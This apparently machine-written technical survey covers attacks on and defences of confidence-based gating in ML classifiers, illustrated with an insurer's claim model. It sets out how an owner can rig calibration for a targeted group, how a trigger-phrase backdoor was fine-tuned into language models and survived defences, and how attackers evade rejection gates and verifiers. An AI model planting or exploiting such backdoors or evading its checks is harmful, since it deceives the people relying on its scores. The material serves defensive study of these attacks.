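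Their lemma shows that an owner can always build such a model. The owner starts with an ordinary feed-forward network and chooses ranges for some of its inputs, such as ages from 18 to 35 and credit scores from 300 to 600. The owner can then construct a second network that gives the same raw scores outside those ranges and adds any non-negative constants to them inside.

The proof does this with extra ReLU units. For an input $x$ and a lower limit $a$, the owner adds units that compute

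$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a - w).$$

This signal is zero below $a$, rises to $w$ over a band of width $w$, and stays there. A mirror-image set of units detects the upper limit. Another unit adds the two signals and subtracts slightly less than $2w$, so it responds only when $x$ is inside both limits. The remaining layers carry that response to the outputs, where the owner scales it as needed. The change must be gradual at the edges of the range because such a network's output can't jump, but the owner can make the band as narrow as he likes.

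Suppose a photograph has raw scores of 5 for "pay", 1 for "pay in part" and 0.5 for "refuse", which gives a confidence of 0.971. Adding 3 to the second score and 3.5 to the third raises both to 4. The model still predicts "pay", but its confidence falls to 0.576 and the claim goes to review. Increasing only the top score would raise the confidence instead. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), lists both denying service and hiding errors among the uses of manipulated uncertainty.

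### Willow trees and home improvement loans

Building such units by hand is laborious, so the researchers also developed a training method called Mirage. The model trains as usual except on the chosen group, where it learns to give the right answer a probability of $\beta + (1-\beta)/K$ and each wrong answer $(1-\beta)/K$, with $K$ being the number of possible answers. With two answers and $\beta$ = 0.2, the right answer gets 0.60 and the wrong one 0.40.

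The table shows four of their tests before and after the attack. The last column is the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin where the attack put the group's scores.

| Prediction | Group made uncertain | Accuracy on the group | ECE | Gap in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid or not | under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.11 |
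| Income above $50,000 | married, professional job | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.09 |
| Age from a photograph | white men | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Kind of object in a photograph | willow trees | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.58 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error rose in every test. If a model is right about 94% of a group's loans but gives them a confidence of 0.60, anyone comparing the two figures can see that the confidence is too low.

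The attack may be harder to detect than the rise in ECE suggests. Willows were only 1% of the pictures, so changing their scores alone could raise the ECE by at most 0.02. It rose by 0.116, so the training must have changed the scores of many other pictures too. An owner who changed only the group's scores, as the lemma allows, would barely change the ECE, so an auditor has to check each confidence bin separately.

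### An audit that keeps the model secret

The owner may refuse to hand over a valuable model, and an auditor who accepts the owner's own list of scores has no way to know that they are real. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Their audit works as follows:

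1. The owner commits to a model, which means sending the auditor cryptographic data that would expose any later change to it.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known answers.
3. For each case, the owner proves that the committed model produced the stated probabilities.
4. The owner sorts the cases into confidence bins and proves that the gap between accuracy and confidence is below an agreed tolerance in every bin.

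The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.79 megabytes of communication per case on a laptop. At that rate, the reference set of 9,000 loans would take about an hour and 25 gigabytes. For the much larger network that estimates age, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph. Its 4,741 reference photographs would take 18 days and 6 terabytes, so an auditor would need many machines or a much smaller sample.

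The audit also covers only the committed model. The owner would have to attach a proof to each decision to show that the customer's score came from that model. A proof takes half a second for a loan, which is no obstacle, but the 333 seconds it takes for a photograph would be an obstacle for the insurer, which handles 10,000 photographs a day.

### What the audit can miss

The reference set has to include the people the owner is targeting. The attack became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of that group's cases from the set. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect needs a broad sample, and even that may include only a few cases from a group as narrow as young home improvers with poor credit.

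A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent either, because ordinary miscalibration can look the same. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate.

A dishonest owner can also distort the scores less. With $\beta$ = 0.8, the loan model's target confidence for the group is 0.90. At that setting, the gap in the affected bin was only 0.04 and the overall ECE was 0.015, within the 0.01 to 0.03 that the researchers suggest an auditor might tolerate. They consider this weaker attack less useful to the owner because the group's scores overlap more with everyone else's. But if the threshold is 0.95, a score of 0.90 is low enough to send an applicant to review. A stricter threshold therefore requires less distortion, and it is also easier to defend as caution.

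### A hidden phrase that makes a language model unsure

Someone other than the owner, such as a contractor who fine-tunes the model, may tamper with it during training. In *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024), Zeng, Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. They fine-tuned four language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. For that half, the training pushed the probabilities of the options towards equality while keeping the original answer the most likely. Mirage later used a similar training objective, but targeted a group of people instead of inputs containing a trigger.

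The trigger could be a short inserted string, a small change of wording such as "The answer is" in place of "Answer:", or a passage in Shakespearean style. With the inserted string, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth. An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the model less certain by any amount, so these figures don't show how many answers would have fallen below a threshold. On medical questions, the rate for one model, Mistral-7B, fell to 57.2%.

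Zeng and colleagues tried three defences on Mistral-7B. Further fine-tuning on clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, and deleting words that looked out of place left it at 98%. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered it to 76.8%. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and attacks that raised the model's uncertainty. A fraudster would instead want a phrase in the claim form that makes the model certain of its answer. An attacker could try to achieve this with the same training method, but Zeng and colleagues did not test it.

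A calibration audit would miss such a backdoor unless the reference set contained the trigger. Two later papers study backdoors that change a model's answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of the training data, so a larger training set may give little protection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that a tester could find the trigger phrase from the model's behaviour only by guessing it, and looks for the phrase in the fine-tuned weights instead. An insurer that rents its model would have to leave that search to the supplier.

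## Can a model be made unsure of manipulated inputs?

A confidence gate would stop adversarial examples if the model were reliably unsure about them, but ordinary networks are not, and many attacks make them more confident. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) explains that a gate can withstand an attacker who knows about it only if the model's confidence is low all around each untampered input, which leaves no high-confidence adversarial example to find. Several groups have tried to train models to behave this way, and others have worked out how much this could improve a gate.

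### Training confidence to fade

The usual defence is adversarial training. The developer alters each training image to make the network misclassify it, changing no pixel by more than a limit $\epsilon$, and trains the network to give the altered image its original label with high confidence. This helps against changes up to $\epsilon$, but slightly larger changes often produce adversarial examples.

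In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele taught their networks to become less sure as an image moves away from the original. Let $d$ be the largest change to any pixel and $K$ the number of possible answers. The target probability for the right answer is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1 - \min\big(1, \tfrac{d}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{10},$$

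and each wrong answer gets $(1-\lambda)/K$. With the insurer's three decisions, the target for the right one is 1 on an untouched photograph, 0.57 at a tenth of the limit, and barely above one third at half the limit. At the limit itself, all three decisions get exactly one third.

Half of each training batch is untouched and the other half attacked. Like MaxConfidence, the attack looks for the most confident wrong answer.

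The researchers hoped that a network that assigned equal probability to every class at the limit would not become confident again beyond it. A threshold could then reject inputs with larger changes, or with kinds of change not used in training. When they gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, their network's confidence fell quickly and stayed low between the two digits. A network with standard adversarial training stayed confident even when the shape was not a digit.

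The fading target also removes a conflict between training examples. Suppose two images lie exactly $\epsilon$ apart and have different right answers, and the first makes up 30% of cases. Adversarial training pushes the network to give both answers with high confidence at both points, so the network can do no better than getting the rarer image wrong, which gives an error rate of 30%. Stutz and colleagues prove that a network trained with their target can get both right, because the target favors no particular answer at distance $\epsilon$.

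### How well it did in its own tests

A model that can decline to answer needs a different error measure. Stutz and colleagues used the confidence-thresholded robust error,

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\big|\{n : f(z) \ne y_n \text{ for some } z \in B_n\}\big|}{\big|\{n : B_n \text{ is not empty}\}\big|},$$

where $y_n$ is the right answer for image $n$, and $B_n$ contains every version of that image within the limit whose confidence reaches the threshold $\tau$. The numerator counts the images for which some allowed change gets a wrong answer accepted. The denominator counts those for which the gate accepts any version, altered or not. If that is 380 images out of 950, the error is 40%. Dividing the 380 by all 1,000 test images would give 38%, the missed manipulation rate against an attacker who always finds the best change.

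They set each threshold at their 1% limit on false rejections, ran seven attacks, some with dozens of restarts, and kept the most damaging result for each image. The table gives the robust error of the three gated networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house numbers from Google Street View.

| Images and allowed change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fading target |
|---|---|---|---|
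| SVHN, every pixel by up to 3% (as in training) | 99.9% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN, every pixel by up to 6% | 100% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| SVHN, limited sum of squared changes | 100% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| SVHN, a few pixels by any amount | 83.7% | 73.6% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, every pixel by up to 3% (as in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| CIFAR-10, every pixel by up to 6% | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limited sum of squared changes | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
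| CIFAR-10, a few pixels by any amount | 84.7% | 74.4% | 23.0% |

The method worked as intended on images of house numbers. On CIFAR-10 it helped against unfamiliar kinds of change, but not against larger changes of the familiar kind. It also reduced accuracy on untouched images less than adversarial training did. Without a confidence threshold, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 10.1% of these images, compared with 16.6% after adversarial training and 8.3% after ordinary training.

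On house numbers, the best single run of an attack produced an error of 23.6% on Stutz and colleagues' network, while all 84 runs combined produced 39.1%. With adversarial training, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. They concluded that their network was harder to attack. But the larger gap also suggests that each run missed many successful alterations, so a better search might find still more.

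### What stronger attacks found

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an attack that aims at each wrong answer in turn. They set the threshold to withhold at most 5% of right answers. On CIFAR-10, the fading-target network was right on 51.7% of the answers it gave under a standard attack, but on only 34.2% under the new attack. A network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

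In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) also aimed attacks at each wrong answer in turn and tried several step sizes. They counted an image as safe if the model classified the untouched version correctly and the attack found no altered version that got a wrong answer past the gate. The table shows the share of safe images for the fading-target networks. The larger limit is a third above the training limit for handwritten digits and twice that limit for the others.

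| Images | Limit | Attack like the original one | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | as in training | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| Handwritten digits | larger | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| House numbers | as in training | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| House numbers | larger | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | as in training | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | larger | 38.2% | 8.8% |

The protection against larger changes almost disappears on house numbers and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary adversarially trained network with a plain confidence threshold had 50.0% of images safe at the training limit and 10.5% at the larger one, so the fading target was now worse at both limits. The fading target kept a real advantage only on handwritten digits, where the ordinary network had no safe images at the larger limit. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with a limited sum of squared changes or with a few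 altered pixels, so the good results for those two kinds of change come only from the original attacks.

### Estimating the probability of the right answer

Pang and colleagues propose a different approach, called rectified rejection. They define true confidence as the probability the model gives to the right answer, whether or not that is its top answer. When the top answer has a probability above 0.5, true confidence would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. It is above 0.5 if the top answer is right and below 0.5 if the top answer is wrong, because the right answer can then have only the remaining probability.

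Nobody can compute the probability a model gives to the right answer without knowing that answer, so a second output, $A(x)$, is trained to help estimate it. $A$ lies between 0 and 1, and the estimate is $A$ times the model's confidence. Suppose the insurer's model gives "pay" 0.70, "refuse" 0.20 and "pay in part" 0.10, so its confidence is 0.70. If "pay" is right, $A$ should be 1, which keeps the estimate at 0.70. If "refuse" is right, $A$ should be about 0.29, which lowers the estimate to 0.20.

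The separation survives small errors in $A$. Suppose $A$ is off by at most $\xi/2$, with $\xi$ below 1, and the gate accepts only answers whose confidence $p$ is above $1/(2-\xi)$. Then $p(1-\xi/2)$ is above one half. For a right answer, $A$ is at least $1-\xi/2$, so the product is above one half. For a wrong answer, the product is at most

$$(1-p) + \frac{p\,\xi}{2} = 1 - p\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big) < \frac12.$$

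With $\xi = 0.2$, a confidence threshold of 0.56 is enough.

However, the proof requires $A$ to be accurate on the attacked image, and an attacker can look for images where it isn't. The gains in practice were small. For an adversarially trained network under attack on CIFAR-10, a plain confidence threshold gave 57.2% accuracy among the accepted answers, and a threshold on the true confidence would have given 88.8%. In a test with a longer attack, replacing plain confidence with the learned estimate raised accuracy from 57.3% to 58.2%.

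Pang and colleagues also attacked both outputs at once. The smallest change that fooled both was about 2.6 times as large as the one that fooled only the classifier, but an older rejection method did nearly as well. Chen and colleagues later found that 48.8% of CIFAR-10 images were safe with rectified rejection, compared with 50.0% for a plain threshold on an adversarially trained network. At the larger limit, the figures were 11.3% with rectified rejection and 10.5% with the plain threshold.

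### Charging for needless rejections

All these measures ignore the cost of withholding an altered input, which is 10 euros for the insurer. An attacker who wants to flood the reviewers is trying to get inputs withheld, and Chen and colleagues found that this was very easy with the fading-target network. For 99.3% of handwritten digits, some change of at most 2% of the brightness range per pixel was enough to make the network withhold the image. This happens because the training target falls quickly. With the 30% training limit used for digits, the target for the right answer has already dropped to 0.55 at a change of 2%.

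One remedy is to penalize the model for rejecting an input, with the largest penalty when the change is small. In one version, the penalty for rejecting an input with a change of size $r$ is $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$, which is 1 for an untouched image and 0 at the largest allowed change, $\epsilon$. In another, the penalty is 1 up to a chosen size and 0 above it. Accepting a wrong answer always carries a penalty of 1. For each image, the attacker causes either a rejection or an accepted error, whichever carries the larger penalty, and the total robust loss is the average of these penalties over all images.

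On CIFAR-10, the fading-target network had a loss of 0.723 when rejecting an image added to the loss only if the image was unaltered. When rejecting images altered by up to a twentieth of the limit also counted, the loss rose to 1.000, the maximum, meaning the attacker could force either an accepted error or a needless review for every test image. The loss of an adversarially trained network with a plain threshold rose only from 0.500 to 0.501.

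Chen and colleagues' own defence checks how close an input is to the decision boundary instead of using the confidence score. The system runs its own attack on each CIFAR-10 image, altering it in ten small steps to try to change the predicted label without changing any pixel by more than about 1.4 brightness levels. If the label changes, the gate withholds the image.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to eight levels, and every correctly classified image is at least six levels from the boundary. Without a gate, the attacker can move an image across the boundary and get a wrong answer accepted. If the gate withholds every image within two levels of the boundary, the attacker has to move the image at least six levels to reach the boundary and more than two levels past it, which exceeds the limit of eight. A change of less than four levels leaves the image more than two levels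 from the boundary, so the gate still accepts the correct answer.

With this gate, 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images were safe on a TRADES network, compared with 50.0% with a confidence threshold. At twice the limit, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. Both gates withheld about 9.6% of untouched images. Testing with a standard attack that ignored the new rule would have given 61.5% instead of 57.1%. Chen and colleagues designed the adapted attacks themselves, so someone else may find better ones, as outsiders did for the fading target. The check also slows each decision, because each of its ten steps takes a forward and a backward pass through the network.

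### Why a robust gate is nearly as hard as a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, a detector that withstands changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. In that sense, noticing that an image is suspicious is not much easier than identifying what it really shows, although it seems so.

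Call a gated model robust to changes of size $e$ on an input $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the right answer and, for every input within distance $e$ of $x$, either gives the right answer or withholds. From such a model, one can build a classifier that always answers. Given an input $\hat x$, which may be an altered version of $x$:

1. Run the gated model on $\hat x$. If it accepts, return its answer.
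2. If it withholds, search every point within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the answer for that point.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

This classifier is right whenever $\hat x$ is within $e/2$ of $x$. An answer from the first step is right because $\hat x$ is within $e$ of $x$. A point found in the second step is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $e$ of $x$, so its accepted answer is also right. The classifier never reaches the third step, because $x$ is within $e/2$ of $\hat x$ and the gated model accepts it.

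Suppose the insurer's gate is robust to changes of eight brightness levels, and it withholds a photograph that a fraudster has altered by four. The original is one of the photographs within four levels of the altered one, and any of these that the gate accepts has the right decision. The insurer could therefore decide the claim without a reviewer by searching for one that the gate accepts. But with 150,000 colour values and nine possible settings for each, the number of candidates to search has more than 143,000 digits. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

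The reverse also holds. A classifier robust to $e/2$ can be given a gate that withholds an input whenever some point within $e/2$ of it gets a different answer. Suppose this gate accepts an altered input within $e$ of $x$. The point halfway between them is within $e/2$ of both. The classifier gives the right answer there, because it is robust around $x$, and it gives the same answer at the altered input, because the gate found no disagreement. So the accepted answer is right. Chen and colleagues' defence approximates this gate quickly by using a ten-step attack instead of a full search for points that get a different answer.

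### What the reduction implies, and what it leaves open

Tramèr used the result to check claims that had looked plausible. He compared the accuracy implied by a published detector's claim at distance $e$ with the accuracy of the best classifier then available at $e/2$. If a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated the implied accuracy by subtracting the false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%.

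Twelve of 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% against changes of a certain size, while the best classifier managed 30% against changes half as large. Another implied a classifier with at least 56% accuracy where the best one reached 10%. On handwritten digits, this second detector was said to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one image for the other.

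The main reason for these figures is that most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. Other researchers later broke several of these detectors. By contrast, the results for two defences with mathematically proven accuracy closely match the theorem. A certified classifier was right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to four brightness levels, and a certified detector was safe on 37% for changes of up to eight.

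The theorem doesn't rule out a robust gate, and robust classifiers presumably can exist, since people recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty. The theorem also doesn't prove any of the 12 claims false, because an extremely slow classifier might do better than a fast one. Tramèr doubts that it would, because nobody has yet found a way to use extra computing time to make classifiers more robust. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that classifiers lack data rather than computing time.

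The theorem doesn't cover some attacks. It applies only to measures of distance in which two steps of $e/2$ never add up to more than $e$. The usual measure for a sticker or patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't have that property. The definition of robustness also doesn't protect inputs that the model gets wrong before anyone alters them. It therefore doesn't cover the fraudster who stages the damage and then only needs to raise the model's confidence in a wrong "pay", even if the gate is perfectly robust in Tramèr's sense.

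### A larger rejection region always costs something

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved a simpler limit for a classifier with two possible answers and a fixed decision boundary. Enlarging the region of inputs where the classifier withholds an answer raises the nominal error, which is the share of untampered inputs that it gets wrong or leaves unanswered. It also lowers the adversarial error, which is the share of altered inputs that it answers wrongly. Both effects hold however the region is chosen.

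The proof consists of counting errors. Let $D$ be the added part of the region. The untampered inputs in $D$ that the classifier got wrong already counted as errors, so the nominal error rises only by the share of untampered inputs that are in $D$ and that it got right. The adversarial error falls by the share of altered inputs that are in $D$ and that it got wrong. Suppose the insurer withholds 300 more honest claims, 285 of which the model got right, and three more of the 20 manipulated claims. Its nominal error rises by nearly three percentage points, and its adversarial error falls by 15.

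The result compares a region only with a larger one that contains it. If two regions have different shapes, one can have both lower nominal error and lower adversarial error. In a one-dimensional example, Al Makdah and colleagues show that a well-placed region gives a lower adversarial error than an arbitrary one at the same nominal error. In the best region, widening any edge slightly reduces the adversarial error by the same amount for each unit of nominal error added.

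They also tested four digit classifiers, with ten possible answers instead of two, and found the same trade-off when they raised the confidence threshold. They leave open whether moving the decision boundary and the rejection region together would give a better trade-off.

### Probes that resist the attack but find fewer errors

A company that can't afford to retrain a large model might train only the part that estimates confidence. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on four vision-language models, after attacking the models' confidence scores without changing their answers. They left the models unchanged and trained new probes on the models' internal states, penalizing each probe whenever the attack moved its score. They trained probes at four penalty strengths, then ran a new attack against each one.

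A probe had to meet two conditions, set before the experiment began, to count as a success. On unaltered pictures, its AUROC had to be higher than the AUROC obtainable from the answer's text alone, which can be predictive if, for instance, "yes" is right more often than "no" in a set of questions. Under attack, its AUROC had to stay above 0.55. No probe met both conditions in any of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

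| Probe | AUROC on untouched pictures | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, yes-or-no questions, lightest penalty | 0.865 | 0.061 |
| Gemma, yes-or-no questions, most robust probe | 0.629 | 0.385 |
| LLaVA, yes-or-no questions, closest to success | 0.755 | 0.536 |

Gemma's most robust probe had lost most of its ability to detect errors, and under attack it still ranked wrong answers above right ones more than half the time. A different penalty on how sharply the score responds to changes also failed.

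Khanmohammadi and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a probe can't change the internal state it reads. It can become steadier only by not using the parts of that state that the attack changes, but those parts also carry the information about errors. In the extreme case, a control that was never given the picture was immune to the attack but too weak to be useful.

The probe experiments did not include retraining the whole model, or even the part that processes the picture. Such retraining could change the internal state itself, as the fading target and adversarial training do in image classifiers. The probes' failure therefore doesn't show that a robust confidence score is impossible.

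### What a certificate covers

Every measured result described so far could get worse if somebody found a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change below a given size can have a certain effect. Randomized smoothing is the leading way to get one for large networks. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input hardly alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

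Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee of this kind for Gaussian noise. They measured a change to a picture by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. Their classifier was provably right on 49% of ImageNet pictures for every change shorter than 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,000 colour values in the insurer's photograph, would move each value by about a third of a brightness level. The attack on the vision-language models could move every value by eight levels, which would be a length of about 12 for such a photograph.

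Smoothing is also slow. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction and certification as the method's main weakness.

A vote discards the confidence, as *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out, because a noisy copy with a confidence of 51% counts as much as one with 99%. That paper averages the confidence over the noisy copies instead, and certifies how far a small change can lower the average. The simplest bound of this type also works upwards. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of length $r$ can move an average confidence $p$ no further than

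$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) \pm r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The table applies this to two of the insurer's claims, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$.

| Model's decision | Confidence before | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.95, the insurer knows that no change of that length can get the wrong decision accepted, or any wrong decision that starts below 0.87. But the two ranges overlap, so an attacker might reverse the ranking by lowering the right decision's score to 0.87 and raising the wrong one's to 0.91, without violating either certificate. Certificates also don't correct cases where a wrong decision already scores above a right one before the attack.

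*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) builds on such bounds to certify calibration. It starts from inputs where no allowed change can alter the prediction or move the confidence outside known limits. But even perfect calibration wouldn't guarantee a useful ranking. In the earlier example of ten claims, method A was perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them at all.

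### Why sets of answers don't solve the problem

Conformal prediction offers another kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of answers instead of one answer with a score, and it uses a labelled sample to choose how large the sets must be to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. With robust versions, the guarantee still holds if somebody alters the inputs within a fixed limit.

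An insurer might accept the AI's decision on a claim when the set contains only one decision, and send the other claims to reviewers. Suppose 70 claims in 100 get a single decision and the other 30 get a set containing all three possible decisions. Those 30 sets are certain to include the right decision, so only 60 of the 70 single decisions need to be right for coverage to reach 90%. One in seven accepted decisions could therefore be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In the worst case, the system could return all three decisions for 90 claims and a single wrong decision for the other ten, so that every accepted decision would be wrong even though coverage was still 90%.

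Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that neither certified confidence nor robust conformal prediction guarantees that a score can still separate right answers from wrong ones when an attack leaves the answers unchanged. They checked seven scores against a condition that would be enough to protect a score from their attack, and none met it. They also tried smoothing on a few combinations of model and question set. It seemed to work against images made to attack the unsmoothed model, but failed when the attack accounted for the smoothing.

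## What should stand beside the threshold?

None of the defences in the last section gave the insurer a confidence score that stays reliable when an attacker targets it. The insurer can still add other measures alongside the threshold, including some that don't use the score.

### A second model that checks the first

A verifier is an independently trained model that receives the photograph, the question and the first model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this by having each of their four vision-language models check the other three, which gave 12 pairs. In every pair, the attacker had a copy of the answering model and had to leave its answer unchanged. Only the attacker's access to the verifier varied. The table shows the average AUROC of the verifier's score.

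| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | Nine pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| No access | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Decisions only | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Full access | 0.287 | 0.223 |

The second column leaves out the three pairs in which Molmo was the verifier. In those pairs, the attack used an imperfect copy of Molmo's image processing, so its gradients were partly wrong. In two of the three, Molmo also did no better than chance before any attack.

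An attacker with no access to the verifier could only reuse pictures made to fool the answering model. The answering model's own score had an AUROC of about 0.05 on those pictures, so the verifier was a real improvement. Against an attacker with full access, the verifier failed much as the internal scores had.

The two middle rows come from different methods, which is why an attacker who sees the verifier's decisions seems to do less damage than one with no access. The no-access test assumes an attacker who knows which answers are right and can pick the more harmful version of each picture. The decisions-only attacker has to search for a change that flips the verdict, and he learns only "right" or "wrong" from each attempt. In ten of the 12 pairs, this search did no more damage than the no-access test's reused pictures, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance. A real attacker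 who saw the decisions could also try the reused pictures, so showing him decisions doesn't make the verifier any safer.

With access only to the decisions, the attacker could flip the verdict on about half the pictures. The first flip took a median of 132 queries on the strongest pair, compared with 52 to 63 on weaker pairs. The pictures the attacker couldn't flip were mostly those on which the verifier was initially most certain.

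Even without an attack, the verifiers ranked answers less accurately than the answering models' own scores, which had median AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.83. So the insurer would do better to keep the confidence threshold and accept a claim only if the verifier also approves. If the verifier withheld 5% of the honest claims that pass the threshold, reviewers would get about 450 more claims a day, at a cost of 4,500 euros. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not test this combination.

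### Hiding the score and limiting attempts

An attacker who sees a score can tell whether each attempt gets him closer. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a security guide called the AI Exchange, therefore advises operators to show confidence with no more precision than the task needs. They can round it, give a broad range or leave it out. This slows attacks that rely on the score, including attempts to copy the model. In the verifier results, the AUROC was 0.601 when the attacker saw only decisions and 0.480 when he saw scores, which gives a rough idea of the benefit.

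Hiding or rounding scores doesn't affect the insurer's claimants, who never see them, but it does limit a firm that rents a model and sets its own threshold. If the supplier rounds scores to the nearest 0.05, then 0.93 and 0.97 both become 0.95, and the firm can no longer accept one and review the other. OWASP allows for showing scores to users who need them, as in medical decision support, but still suggests rounding them or adding noise.

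Even if the score is hidden, an attacker can make small changes and see when the decision flips. OWASP warns that hiding the score is a fragile defense if used alone. The insurer's fast payments reveal the outcome within a minute. To conceal which claims skipped review, it would have to hold every payment until the slowest review was finished, and honest customers would lose the quick answer the gate was supposed to give them.

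Limiting queries slows the search. OWASP recommends one limit per user and another for all users together, and gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, which would take about a week at one query a minute. The delay may be shorter in practice, because NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports in its taxonomy of attacks that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 hours at the same rate.

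The insurer can set a much stricter limit, since few drivers damage their cars twice in a week. At five photographs a day, the 52 to 132 queries needed for a first flip in the verifier tests would take 11 to 27 days. A repair shop that files claims for its customers would need a higher limit. Some services can't impose a limit at all, and OWASP gives emergency dispatch and real-time fraud detection as examples.

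An attacker can get around the query limit by opening several accounts. They can also prepare the photograph on another model and send it once, which no query limit will prevent.

### Auditing claims that the gate accepted

In the earlier example, attackers who knew of the gate got 18 manipulated claims accepted each day, among 9,000 accepted claims in all. Suppose the insurer picks 2% of the accepted claims at random and has somebody examine them. If it audits a share $a$ of accepted claims and $n$ manipulated ones get through each day, the chance of drawing at least one in $d$ days is

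$$P = 1 - (1-a)^{nd}.$$

For one day this is $1 - 0.98^{18}$, or about 30.5%. For ten days it is $1 - 0.98^{180}$, or about 97%.

An auditor who draws a manipulated claim must also recognise it. If auditors recognise a share $r$ of the manipulated claims they see, $a$ in the formula becomes $ar$. The earlier reviewers caught a third of good forgeries. At that rate, the chance of detecting at least one falls to 11% for one day and 70% for ten. Manipulated claims are also even rarer among accepted claims (one in 500) than in the review queue, and people tend to miss rare things. Auditors therefore need evidence that the model didn't have, such as repair records or a second look at the car.

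An attacker can't influence random selection for audit by changing the confidence score. He can only reduce his chance of being audited by sending fewer claims, and a single doctored photograph has a 98% chance of avoiding the audit.

The audits would require 180 reviews a day, costing 1,800 euros, and the insurer's reviewers have just enough spare time for them. On average, they would include 0.36 manipulated claims a day, which would have cost the insurer only 72 euros. Audits are therefore a poor way to stop fraud directly, but they reveal a failure of the gate that could otherwise continue for months. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one manipulated claim on any given day, the insurer would need to audit about 15% of accepted claims, more than the gate sends to review.

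Audits give only a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the auditors find four manipulated claims among 1,800 in ten days. Even if they never miss one, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 51 manipulated claims accepted per day.

### Review whatever the confidence

The insurer can also send every claim above 5,000 euros to a reviewer, whatever its score. The cost rule alone would set a threshold of 0.998 for such a claim, but an attacker who can reach 0.998 would collect the full amount. If 3% of the 9,000 accepted claims are that large, this policy adds 270 reviews a day, at a daily cost of 2,700 euros. The extra reviews pay for themselves if they stop slightly more than one such fraud every two days.

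A fraudster who learns the limit will claim 4,900 euros instead. The limit still caps what he can take with one photograph, and the insurer can add up each customer's claims over a year to stop him from getting around it by sending several.

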